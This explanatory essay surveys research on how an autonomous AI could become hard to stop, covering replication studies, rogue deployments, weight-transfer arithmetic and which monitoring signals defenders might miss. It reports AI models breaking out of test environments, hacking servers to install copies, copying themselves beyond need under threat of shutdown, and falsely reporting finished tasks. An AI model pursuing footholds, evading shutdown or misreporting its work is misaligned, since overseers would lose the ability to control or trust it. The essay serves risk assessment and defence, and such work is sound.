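# What an autonomous AI would need to become hard to stop: compute, money, credentials, persistence and human helpers

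## What does it mean for an AI to be hard to stop?

An AI system is hard to stop when the people responsible for it want to shut it down but cannot readily do so. Every AI model runs on physical machines that somebody owns, powers and pays for, so in principle somebody can always switch it off. In practice, those people have to know that the system is running and where, and act before it spreads to machines outside their authority. Research on the problem looks at how computing power, money, access credentials, a lasting presence on a machine and willing human helpers could keep an AI running against its operators' wishes. A resource or position of this kind is called a foothold.

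Being hard to stop is part of a larger problem, loss of control, which the European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI lists among four systemic risks that developers have to assess. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) uses the International AI Safety Report's distinction between passive and active loss of control. Passive loss of control happens when people hand important decisions to AI systems, out of trust or under competitive pressure, until the decisions are too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Nobody tries to stop the AI in that case. Active loss of control involves AI systems that circumvent or oppose human oversight, and footholds such as compute, money and credentials matter for this kind.

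The usual explanation of why an AI would collect footholds is instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources and staying in operation are useful for almost any goal. But Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, from the safety organisation Apollo Research, that malfunctions could trigger a loss of control even if researchers had solved the problem of giving AI systems the right goals. A defender therefore needs a way to shut a system down whatever the reason for its behaviour.

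### What an agent runs on

A trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the file and enough compute, meaning processors and memory, can run the model. A running model only produces text, and other software has to turn it into actions.

*Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes a simple version of this arrangement. A control program, called scaffolding, sends the model a goal and a list of available actions. The model generates text naming its next action. The scaffolding carries out that action on a virtual machine, a computer simulated in software, such as by running a command or opening a web page. It then adds the action and its result to the model's input, and the cycle repeats. A model connected to tools in this way is called an agent.

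People supplied almost everything else. The researchers gave the agent an Amazon cloud account for a task that involved installing a second model, an account with the telephone service Twilio for a phone-call task, and an email address and a debit card for a simulated phishing test. The agents often failed to open accounts with web services, such as email providers, on their own. They also did not hold their own weights. The scaffolding sent its requests over the internet to GPT-4 and Claude, which ran on servers controlled by OpenAI and Anthropic.

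An agent like this depends on model weights, compute to run them, a network connection, accounts and someone who pays. Computer systems treat whoever holds an account's credentials (passwords, keys or tokens) as authorised to use it. Each dependency also gives somebody a way to intervene. With the 2023 agents, OpenAI could have refused the requests to GPT-4, Amazon could have closed the cloud account, the bank could have blocked the card, and the researchers could have switched off the virtual machine. Any one of them could have ended the run, or at least crippled it, in minutes.

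### The origin of the idea

Kinniment and colleagues worked in the evaluations team of the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Their report introduced the phrase "autonomous replication and adaptation", or ARA. An AI system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can do all of the following without human help:

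- make money, for instance by freelance work or cybercrime;
- turn money or other resources into more computing power;
- install its weights and scaffolding on new systems, and improve itself;
- recognise when a strategy is failing and change to another.

The narrower term autonomous replication means getting copies of a model running on new machines and keeping them running, without human help. The team tested four agents on twelve tasks that it considered easier than ARA. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, and the team judged that the agents were far from the threshold.

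The team deliberately left stealing the weights from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be informative after a leak or theft, when the weights might be readily available to the AI and outsiders could train the model further for harmful ends. The same reasoning applies to models whose developers publish the weights. The team was concerned about scale. Once a system can multiply outside human control, an assessor has to consider what thousands or millions of copies might accomplish over years, as well as what one copy does in one session.

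ARA describes an ability, but whether an agent lasts also depends on what other people are able and willing to do. The four items on the list are mostly about how an agent grows, and they barely cover what happens when someone opposes it. An agent might earn money, rent a server and install itself there, but the server's owner could remove it as soon as they receive a complaint.

### What stopping involves

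The simplest way to stop an AI is to end its process, which means halting the program on a particular machine. This takes seconds and requires administrative control of the machine, which an engineer at the company that runs it usually has. But the program's files remain, and many programs start again automatically when the computer restarts. One of the twelve tasks from 2023 was to write a script that restarts the agent whenever its virtual machine restarts, which is routine system administration. Security specialists use the term "persistence" for the ability to stay active on a system, or return to it, after restarts, clean-ups and attempts at removal.

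The service that issued an account, or an administrator at the organisation that holds it, can revoke the account without knowing which machine the agent is on. The agent then loses whatever the account gave it access to, such as a cloud server, a mailbox or a model. It keeps running with less access if it has a second account, or its own copy of model weights on a machine that the revoked account did not control.

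Removing every copy is much harder. Someone has to find all the copies, including dormant ones on disks and in backups, and then the owner of each machine has to delete them or let somebody else do so. The owners may be companies in different countries, or private people who don't know that anything is running on their computers. Engineers at an AI company have no authority over these owners. A cloud provider has authority over its own servers, but may have no reason to suspect that a paying customer is software. Defenders can't remove every copy of an open-weight model, because anyone can download the weights, so they have to settle for shutting down the copies that do harm and closing the accounts behind them.

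### Degrees of difficulty

An AI can be hard to stop to different degrees. In the easiest case, one operator can shut the system down. In harder cases, no single organisation can do so, but several can if they act together. For example, the developer might withdraw model access while two cloud providers close accounts and a payment company freezes funds. In the hardest cases, nobody can stop the system quickly, because too many copies sit in too many places or because nobody knows where they are. Speed matters because police and courts can reach a great many machines given months, but the harm may be complete long before they finish.

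These degrees are distinct from the seriousness of the harm. Stix and colleagues sort loss-of-control scenarios into three classes by severity and by how difficult it is to interrupt the course of the harm. A "deviation" causes some damage but is relatively easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, though possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with human extinction as the example. The scheme is useful for setting priorities but of little use for judging how hard an AI is to shut down. When Stix and colleagues plotted twelve scenarios from the literature, they used economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and difficulty of interruption, so the plot cannot fully separate the two. The middle class is also unclear, because Uuk and colleagues restate bounded loss of control as high in severity and *low* in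 persistence, which fits poorly with the original description of it as difficult to contain.

Official definitions also differ on recovery. The Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities, reserves the term "loss of control" for cases with "no clear path to regaining control", whereas in the EU code the term does not necessarily imply that the loss is irreversible. An AI that took six companies two weeks to remove would fall outside the Singapore definition, but it would still be hard to stop.

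METR's *Progress Report* (2026) defines a rogue deployment as a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. METR judges how robust such a deployment is by whether the agents could hide one of significant scale from an active investigation by the company, and whether it could withstand a high-priority effort by the company to shut it down. METR concluded that the agents inside four leading companies in early 2026 could plausibly start a minimal rogue deployment but could not make one robust in either respect.

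*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) defines a self-sovereign agent as one that works without real-time human oversight, acquires and spends enough resources to sustain itself with no fixed human sponsor, and adapts when its environment changes. Such an agent can also migrate or copy itself across different infrastructures, so that shutdown by any single actor becomes "practically difficult". Most of this closely resembles the 2023 ARA list, but the definition also refers to the people who might try to shut the agent down.

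METR's yardstick is based on how hard a single company tries to stop an AI, while Qu and colleagues consider how many parties it would take. An agent would still meet their condition on shutdown if a developer, a cloud provider and a payment firm could stop it together in an afternoon but none of them could do so alone. Their definition of a self-sovereign agent doesn't depend on secrecy or permission, so somebody could launch one openly and on purpose, in which case it would not be a rogue deployment. Conversely, a rogue deployment on a company's own servers might have no income and last only until an engineer noticed it.

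Both definitions are imprecise, since neither "high-priority effort" nor "practically difficult" specifies a number of hours. METR's is more practical inside a company, which can stage an investigation or a shutdown drill and time it. On the open internet, where no single organisation is in charge, the number of parties who must cooperate is a better guide to how hard an AI is to stop.

### Three settings

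Where an agent runs determines which of these parties matter. Redwood Research's 2024 essay *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, which introduced the term "rogue deployment", distinguished agents running inside the developer's data centre from agents on hardware the developer does not control. Open-weight models make a third case useful.

An agent inside the company that built the model needs no money or identity of its own, because the weights and compute are already in place and the company pays the bills. The company has authority over nearly everything involved, but it would have difficulty noticing unauthorised agents because they would run among a great many authorised ones, using the same machines for similar-looking work.

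An agent can run on outside machines that are rented or broken into. Somebody has to pay for a rented machine, and the provider keeps a record of the customer, sometimes after an identity check. A hacked machine requires no rent, but its owner may notice the activity and clean the machine. Either way, the agent needs a copy of the weights on the machine or a connection to a model running elsewhere. If it relies on a connection, whoever runs the model can still stop the agent, wherever its scaffolding is.

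Copies of an open-weight model also have to run on somebody's machine, so this setting overlaps with rented and hijacked hardware. But nobody needs to steal the weights, and the developer, who would otherwise be the first to act, cannot recall them or cut off access. Defenders can then act only against machines, accounts and payments.

Public discussion often conflates different kinds of rogue AI activity. In October 2026, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) proposed names for four of them: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in is gaining unauthorised access to somebody's system by technical means or trickery, much as human criminals do. Breaking out, in the ordinary sense, means leaving the environment meant to contain the AI. Both had happened by the time Sourbut wrote. *AI's alarming new skill* (Axios, 2026) reported OpenAI's disclosure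 that its models had broken out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) noted that Anthropic models had also got out of internal testing. Full escape and insider infiltration were still hypothetical, though Sourbut thought them "perhaps nearby".

Breaking out of a test environment or into another company's network doesn't by itself make an AI hard to stop. An AI that breaks out of a test environment has shown skill and done something it shouldn't, but it may still be running on its developer's processors, where one engineer can shut it down. One that breaks into another company's network may gain credentials or a place to run, or it may gain nothing lasting. Full escape, in which a model operates beyond its developer's reach, comes closest to what people usually fear. It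 would require footholds that survive after the escape is detected. Insider infiltration would instead take place within an organisation, where an AI could have plenty of access and exploit people's trust.

### Why the minimum is not a number

No single number of processors or dollars separates a harmless AI from one that is out of control, because what an AI needs to keep running against opposition depends on too many other things. There is a minimum for running a model at all, since a given set of weights needs a certain amount of memory, which can't be reduced without changing the model. But a single copy that an administrator can end with one command is not hard to stop, even if it has more than enough memory.

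An agent short of one resource may get by with more of another. It can buy compute with money or get it without money through a credential for a well-supplied cloud account, and a human helper can provide money, accounts or hardware. The ARA definition allows for this, since it includes "money or other resources" and any source of income. A defender who measures only one resource can therefore badly misjudge the agent's overall resources. Substitution has limits, though. Money is of little use to an agent that cannot open an account anywhere, and if an agent has ten accounts with one provider, that provider can close them all.

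How hard an agent is to stop also depends on the defender. The same dozen agents, with the same resources, might run for months at a company that keeps poor records of its computing jobs, but for less than an hour at one that accounts for every processor. METR's yardstick specifies an active investigation and a high-priority shutdown effort, because an agent that nobody is looking for needs hardly anything to keep going.

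Stix and colleagues emphasise the same outside conditions because researchers do not yet understand well how an AI's own abilities and tendencies contribute to a loss of control. They look at where an organisation deploys a system, what actions its surroundings make possible, and which of those it has permission to take, and they recommend granting no more permission than the task requires. Their term "state of vulnerability" covers systems that have enough access to cause a loss of control and systems that could acquire that access independently. On that view, counting only what an AI holds today is too narrow, because an agent with no money but permission to create cloud accounts may be closer to the threshold than one that has money but no way to spend it.

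## What have tests of self-replication shown?

Researchers test self-replication in two ways. One is to split the job into separate tasks, such as renting a server or copying a very large file, and score an agent on each. The other is to give an agent the whole job and check at the end whether a working copy is running. The Alignment Research Center's team used separate tasks in 2023, and its agents completed only the easiest. The results didn't show how far an agent would get if someone else supplied what it couldn't obtain itself.

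### The Fudan "red line" claim

Several international statements on AI safety list self-replication among a few "red lines" that AI should not cross. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that two open-weight models had already crossed it, although OpenAI and Google had rated their own, stronger models at the lowest level of risk. The researchers, at Fudan University in Shanghai, ran ten trials each with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, in versions with about 70 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights). Llama produced a live, separate copy of itself in five trials and Qwen in nine.

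But the researchers had given the agents most of what they needed to replicate. They told each agent to replicate itself, started it in the folder containing its code and weights, and let it type commands on a machine powerful enough to run two copies. In the ten trials the copy ran on the same machine, though the team had earlier seen an agent copy itself between two computers on a local network. The agents did not have to earn money, find compute or get past anyone's security. Of the abilities in the 2023 definition of autonomous replication and adaptation, the trials mainly tested installation, along with some capacity to recover from mistakes.

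Installation still sometimes took more than 30 steps. In three failed trials, Llama failed to identify what a copy needed in order to run. In another, an agent trying to diagnose a fault shut down the program that was running its own model, which ended the trial.

In the paper's most alarming demonstration, a system avoided shutdown by copying itself. This also depended on the researchers, who had added code instructing the system to replicate whenever a shutdown order arrived. The result matters for misuse because a malicious person could build the same system, but it is not evidence that a model would choose to copy itself.

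A larger study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, March 2025), tested 32 models and found that 11 could produce a working copy. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters and could run on a personal computer. Success rose with size, from 10% of trials at 14 billion parameters to 70% at 123 billion. This time the copy had to run on a separate target machine, simulated on the same physical server, and the agent had to install any missing software. Success was still defined as copying to a device that the system already "has access to".

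Pan and colleagues argue for testing the whole job because a full copy of an agent can make further copies, whereas OpenAI's and Google's tasks included installing some other open-source model. They are right that a full copy is a more serious result. Their trials provide good evidence that, by early 2025, an agent with its own weights and a suitable machine could often install itself, but much less evidence about how it would obtain the machine.

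### RepliBench

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, set out to cover the parts that other tests had missed. Its researchers worked backwards from the outcome they feared, an agent spreading copies of itself across the internet, to the abilities that outcome would require. The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, published in April 2025, groups these abilities into four domains:

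- obtaining weights, by getting them out of a protected environment;
- obtaining resources, meaning money or compute;
- replicating onto compute, by installing and starting a copy on a new machine;
- persistence, by keeping access to that machine and staying out of human control for long periods.

The benchmark has 86 tasks in 20 families across the four domains, though one passage of the institute's announcement gives 65 tasks. The institute ran everything in an isolated environment and, where it could, simulated outside services such as cloud providers and payment companies.

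The institute tested seven leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when the institute used only the hardest variants. The score, called pass@10, measures how often a model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. This standard is generous, because an agent that succeeds in only 7% of independent attempts has a 52% chance of at least one success in ten. Failed attempts may not matter when an agent is configuring a server, but nine failed attempts to get weights out of a company's network would give the security team nine chances to notice.

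Models did well where a website or program had a clear interface. They could navigate cloud providers' sites, choose a server of the right size and send cryptocurrency. They failed the identity check completely, and struggled to set up copies that would keep running reliably or to extract weights protected by more realistic defences. The institute expected identity-check scores to improve substantially as models got better at generating images.

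The scores may also understate what some models could do, because some low scores reflect unwillingness or carelessness as well as inability. The institute saw models report finishing tasks they hadn't started, refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated, and skip parts of a task that looked ethically dubious.

The institute intended RepliBench mainly as a way to rule out replication. A model that fails any of the component tasks probably cannot replicate, but a model that passes them all may still fail to combine them. However, some routes to replication don't require every task. A model with open weights could spread through hacked machines without stealing its weights or passing an identity check, which are two of the hardest parts of RepliBench.

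The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave later results in December 2025. On 11 of the 20 evaluations, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. These are plain success rates, so they aren't comparable with the pass@10 scores.

The improvement was uneven. In the third quarter of 2025, the five best models were strongest at obtaining compute and money, the early stages of replication, and weaker at installing themselves on new machines and keeping access to them. A real attempt would have to succeed at every stage. If an agent had a 60% chance at each of four stages and one try at each, it would complete all four about 13% of the time. Retries would raise that figure, and a watchful defender would lower it. The UK AI Security Institute judged that models were unlikely to succeed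 in real-world conditions, and reported no case of a model spontaneously trying to replicate.

### Palisade's break-in tests

By May 2026 the later stages had become much less of an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) removed the most generous condition of the Fudan trials, access to the target machine. The researchers, from the non-profit Palisade Research, told an agent to break into a second server and leave a copy of a model running on it. They counted a run as a success only if the copy answered requests.

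Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of Claude and GPT private, so the researchers asked those models to install Alibaba's open-weight Qwen instead, as Min explains in *AI models can hack computers and self-replicate onto new machines*. The table gives results for the first target server.

| Model acting | Weights it copied | Working copies, leaving out refusals | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
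| Claude Opus 4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 2 of 36 (6%) | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 6 of 37 (16%) | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 (81%) | 72% |
| GPT-5 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 47 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 | Qwen3.5-122B | 0 of 85 (0%) | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 (33%) | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 9 of 47 (19%) | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 0 of 25 (0%) | 0% |
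| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 4 of 31 (13%) | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 16 of 48 (33%) | 27% |

Anthropic released Opus 4 in May 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026, so the rise from 6% to 81% took less than a year. Hardly any of the rise came from better hacking, since all three Claude models gained full control of the target in nearly every run they did not refuse, including all 36 with Opus 4. But Opus 4 moved the weights across in only 8 of those runs. Opus 4.5 moved them in 32 of 37 and usually failed later, when trying to get the copy to respond. Opus 4.6 rarely failed at either step. The models had therefore improved at replicating onto compute, one of the two domains where the UK institute had found models weakest a few months before.

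Claude copied Qwen's weights in these runs, not its own. If Anthropic had cut off access to Claude, the remaining copy would have had only Qwen's abilities, and Qwen succeeded far less often when it did the job itself. Air and colleagues present the results for closed models as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. The Qwen results are the ones to use for judging the present danger of an AI copying its own weights. Refusals also had a large effect on the results. GPT-5.4 refused in 46 of its 82 runs, and Qwen3.5-122B in 77 of 124. Refusals varied with how the researchers worded the task, so a defender can't count on them.

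The researchers also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They started one agent, running on Qwen3.6-27B, on a rented machine and set up three target machines elsewhere. With no further human input, the agent and its copies took over all three in 2 hours and 41 minutes, moving through Canada, the United States, Finland and India. The researchers then stopped the experiment while the last copy was still working. Because this was a single demonstration, it gives no success rate for chains. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the share of runs that produced a working copy was 19% on the first target, 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each later series began from a copy that had already succeeded, so an agent with one try at each target would complete all three about once in a thousand attempts, though an agent that could keep trying would do much better.

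### Would a real network notice?

Critics of the Palisade study questioned how well its results apply to computers that people actually defend, though they did not dispute the numbers themselves. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* (2026), Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the experiment as "a sequence of fairly standard cybersecurity intrusion tasks". The servers had deliberate flaws, and the researchers had told the agents to replicate. Experts who spoke to Live Science also pointed to the size of the files. The larger Qwen model takes up about 119 gigabytes, and moving that much data through a monitored company network would probably attract attention. Watkins thought it infeasible for now for a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos to copy itself, because of the hardware it needs.

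Air and colleagues acknowledge that each target had a single, easy flaw and none of the defensive layers a company would normally add, and that each stored login details where real applications rarely keep them. They gave the agent the target's address and ensured that the target had suitable processors. They think that finding reachable, weakly protected servers with such processors on the open internet is probably the main obstacle to replication outside the laboratory, but they did not test this step.

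The researchers agree that a replicating agent produces visible signs, including large file transfers, unusual processor use, newly started model servers and network scanning, but they give reasons why defenders might still miss it. The agents moved the files and set up the copies differently from run to run, so defenders can't look for one fixed pattern. Companies that work with AI also routinely move large models. And each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, whereas the median intrusion in the security firm Mandiant's 2024 figures went undiscovered for 10 days.

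That last comparison is weaker than it looks, because the 10-day figure comes from intrusions of every type, many by people who took care to stay quiet. Moving 119 gigabytes in an hour means sustaining more than 260 megabits a second, which is far more conspicuous than a stolen password. The point about AI companies is stronger, because the machines that can run the model are mostly in places where such transfers are routine. The transfer would stand out in an ordinary office, but few machines there could run the model. Monitoring for large files therefore works best where replication is hardest. It works poorly where replication is easiest, unless the data centre keeps a record of which transfers somebody authorised.

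A month later, another test addressed one of the gaps in Palisade's work. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), mainly at the University of Toronto and the University of Cambridge, built a worm (malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine) that used an open-weight model to decide how to attack each one. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. The worm had no prior information about the network's layout or flaws. On average, it took control of 23.1 machines and placed copies of itself on 20.4, and the longest line of copies ran to seven generations.

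Not all of these copies could have worked on their own. The model needed a graphics processor, so copies on machines without one sent their requests to a copy that had one. A defender who found and disconnected the machines with graphics processors would have left the other copies unable to plan. The researchers had also planted common real-world flaws throughout the network and deliberately given the worm no means of hiding. The experiment measured how far such software spreads when it doesn't try to hide, but it doesn't show whether a monitored network would have stopped it on the first day.

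A human team designed this worm, and when people release such software on purpose, it hardly matters whether the model tends to spread on its own. Watkins considers criminals with AI agents the more realistic near-term concern. For an AI acting against its operators, its tendencies matter as well as its capabilities.

### Copying under threat of termination

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory tested whether models would replicate without being asked to. They placed 21 models, one at a time, in a realistic server cluster and had each manage a service that it was itself part of. Each model had ten trials in each of two settings. In one, user requests surged and the model had to bring the load back to a healthy level. In the other, an automated process kept shutting down instances of the service to save resources,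 and the model had to keep the service available. The instructions never mentioned replication, though starting more copies was a natural way to do either job.

Because some copying was legitimate, the researchers counted excess. Their overuse rate is the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the task required. They combined it with other measures in a risk score,

risk = R × (0.5 × O + 0.5 × C),

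where R is the share of trials with at least one new copy, O is the overuse rate, and C is the total number of copies, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Under heavy load, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B both made copies in every trial, but only Qwen made too many, which it did every time. Their success rates alone would not have shown this difference. Under threat of termination, Claude Sonnet 4 made too many copies in 90% of trials and Qwen2.5-72B in none. Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from never making too many copies to doing so in 70% of trials, and in 70% of trials it set up a separate deployment that the automated process was not shrinking. Zhang and colleagues conclude that more than half of the models showed a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure.

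That conclusion needs care, because an agent that created a separate deployment may have been following instructions with too little restraint. The agents had orders to keep the service running "despite these ongoing reductions", nobody had told them to limit copies, and the researchers defined completing the task as creating a separate deployment. The closed models also ran on their developers' servers, so Anthropic, for example, could have stopped every copy of a Claude agent at once.

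The researchers then told four of the models, in the load task only, not to consume or interfere with any cluster resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped copying itself, and OpenAI's o4-mini went from making copies in 90% of trials to 20%. Qwen3-32B, run without its step-by-step reasoning, fell only from 100% to 90%, although its overuse rate fell from 100% to 70%. Zhang and colleagues write that the Claude models ceased all replication, but their table shows Claude Sonnet 4 still making copies in every trial, without overuse. A written rule evidently restrains some models and not others, which is a reason to also enforce limits in the cluster's settings.

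When the researchers added a warning that the agent would be shut down if it failed, o4-mini's copying rate rose from 20% to 30%. They interpreted this as survival pressure overriding a constraint. With ten trials per condition, the rise amounts to one extra trial, and the other three models copied no more often than before. The number of trials with overuse also rose for o4-mini, from zero to two. These results are enough to justify a larger experiment, but hardly enough to support a general claim about self-preservation.

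The paper's data only partly support another of its findings, that step-by-step reasoning makes models more restrained. In the load task, reasoning lowered Qwen3-32B's overuse from 100% to 80%. Under threat of termination, however, the paper's table shows overuse in 70% of trials with reasoning and 40% without. The paper still lists a higher risk score for the version without reasoning, 0.85 against 0.70. Under the formula, an overuse rate of 40% allows a score of at most 0.70, so the two scores were probably swapped.

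*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) includes the termination scenario in a broader set of safety tests, adding it to an earlier replication test in which agents could keep a service available just by enlarging it in place. It identifies agents that ignore resource quotas or instructions not to proliferate as a particular concern. An operator can easily check for both, because a cluster keeps its own count of what is running.

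### From component tasks to lasting copies

An agent that passes every component task, or replicates from start to finish in a laboratory, might still be unable to keep copies running in the outside world. The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that even a perfect score on RepliBench, the institute's own benchmark, would not necessarily mean that a model could replicate, or that it would try to.

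Assessments of the evidence have differed partly because they mix these levels. Uuk and colleagues rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative", the lowest grade in their scheme, because the 2025 Fudan study suggested that models could replicate and RepliBench suggested that they could not. The two results are compatible, because a model can install itself on a machine it already controls and still fail an identity check or lose access to a server a week later. The rating also covers only models released up to mid-2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (February 2026) described the relevant abilities as rudimentary and said that combining them over long periods in real environments was beyond current systems. Palisade and the Toronto group have since combined several of them, in one case for a week, though not in real environments. The hardware requirement may also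 fall. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) estimates that small models may be months away from replicating on cheap household devices.

Company safety rules, by contrast, now give self-replication less weight. Anthropic once treated autonomous replication as a trigger for stronger safeguards, then downgraded it to a checkpoint, and in 2026 dropped it from the relevant thresholds. OpenAI moved it from its tracked abilities to a research category, so a high result no longer holds up a release. Air and colleagues describe these changes, which both companies made before the group published its results.

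These tests provide the least evidence on whether copies can last. The Fudan trials ended soon after a copy responded, and Palisade stopped its chain after three takeovers. The closest thing to an opponent in any of these experiments was the automated process in Shanghai, which shut down instances on a schedule, with no check on why new ones kept appearing. A human administrator would have investigated and could have withdrawn the agent's permission to create more.

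Better experiments can close only part of this gap. Uuk and colleagues point out that researchers may be unable to get fully realistic evidence about the most dangerous abilities responsibly. For example, it would be irresponsible to release a replicating agent on the internet to see how long it lasts. Researchers could instead let a team of defenders hunt one on a closed network and record how long they take to find and remove each copy.

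## How much compute would it need, and where could it run?

In all these tests, a copy could run only on hardware with enough memory for its weights. Most of the world's computers cannot hold a very large model, but many can hold a small one. The size of the weights also affects how long a copy takes to move between machines and how likely somebody is to notice.

### The memory arithmetic

Each of the parameters in a model's weights takes up a fixed amount of storage. So

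memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bytes per parameter.

Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, one byte or half a byte. Using fewer bytes makes the file smaller but rounds the numbers more coarsely, which usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. At one byte each, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes (GB). If each graphics processor in a data centre has 80 GB of memory, holding the model takes at least 13 of them (1,000 ÷ 80 = 12.5). A model with nine billion parameters at half a byte each takes up 4.5 GB, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

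| Parameters | Bytes each | Size of weights | Fewest 80 GB processors | Transfer at 1 gigabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 GB | 1 | 4 seconds |
| 9 billion | 0.5 | 4.5 GB | 1 | 36 seconds |
| 26 billion | 0.5 | 13 GB | 1 | under 2 minutes |
| 122 billion | 1 | 122 GB | 2 | 16 minutes |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 13 | 2.2 hours |
| 5 trillion | 1 | 5,000 GB | 63 | 11 hours |

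The table includes the last row because *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some frontier models may have more than 5 trillion parameters. Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter counts.

Real file sizes roughly match these figures. The larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests has 122 billion parameters and takes up about 119 GB. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, used a one-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 at half a byte per parameter. The file was 768 megabytes, about 50% larger than the formula predicts. Compression often leaves some parts of a model at higher precision, and in a small model those parts can make up much of the file.

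The processor counts are minimums for running a model at a useful speed. A running model also needs memory for the text it is working on, which can be a lot for an agent with a long history of actions. The count falls if each parameter takes up less memory or each processor has more. At half a byte per parameter, the trillion-parameter model would fit on seven 80 GB processors, and at one byte it would fit on six 192 GB processors. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word. That makes them faster but saves little memory, because the next word may need different parameters.

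Many agents can share one set of weights in memory, each with its own task and history. A defender who finds 13 processors running an unauthorised model may have found dozens of agents, but shutting down those processors would stop them all.

### Moving the weights

Network speeds are measured in bits, and a byte is eight bits, so a 1,000 GB file is 8,000 gigabits. Sending it at one gigabit a second takes about 2.2 hours, and sending the 4.5 GB file takes 36 seconds. Over a home connection that uploads at 20 megabits a second, the large file would take more than four and a half days and the small one half an hour.

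Defenders have an advantage when a closed model is being copied out of its developer's network, because the transfer is large and takes a long time. Outbound transfers like this are unusual, since a company that serves a model to customers sends out text and seldom the model itself. The company can also limit how much data leaves its network.

The advantage mostly disappears with small open-weight models. A 4.5 GB file is about the size of a film, and Zhou and Freeman note that a copy could download its weights from a public site, as ordinary developers do every day. A network administrator could then learn very little from the transfer alone. A better sign would be a normally idle device using its processor heavily for hours afterwards.

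### Anthropic's experiments with cheap devices

Zhou and Freeman of Anthropic's Frontier Red Team investigated whether an AI could replicate without any data-centre hardware. They ran separate experiments on installing, running and spreading a model.

The installation experiment tested whether a small model could cope with unfamiliar hardware. A model with nine billion parameters managed to get a model loaded and producing text on eight of nine types of hardware. Conventional malware generally works only on the kinds of device its developers prepared for. Zhou and Freeman argue that an AI could work out an unfamiliar device for itself, in which case obscure devices would no longer be safe just because nobody had bothered to attack them.

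To test whether cheap devices could run a larger model together, the researchers split a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4 across 15 television boxes. Nolan reports that each box cost about $55 and had 4 GB of memory, too little to hold the model alone. The 15 boxes, which cost about $825 in total, ran the model but produced only 0.39 tokens a second. A token is a fragment of text, on average somewhat shorter than an English word, so this is roughly a thousand words an hour.

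That is very slow for an agent. If each step of a task takes 500 tokens of reasoning and commands, one step would last 21 minutes. An installation of 30 steps, a length some of the Fudan trials exceeded, would take almost 11 hours, not counting the time the model needs to read the results of its actions.

For the experiment on spreading, the researchers set up eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices, isolated them behind a firewall and placed a worm on one. Its task was to reach the other machines and set up a working model on each. GLM-5.2, a larger model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the only open-weight model that completed the whole cycle, reaching all eight machines in four of five trials. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the steps but made mistakes when they had to do them in sequence. Some of that weakness may be fairly easy to reduce, since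 when small models could leave notes for later copies, their success rate at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

Zhou and Freeman forecast that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, one will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026, and small replicators that carry their own weights may be possible soon after. They expect such a replicator to spread slowly, with the number of infected devices doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no central point to switch off.

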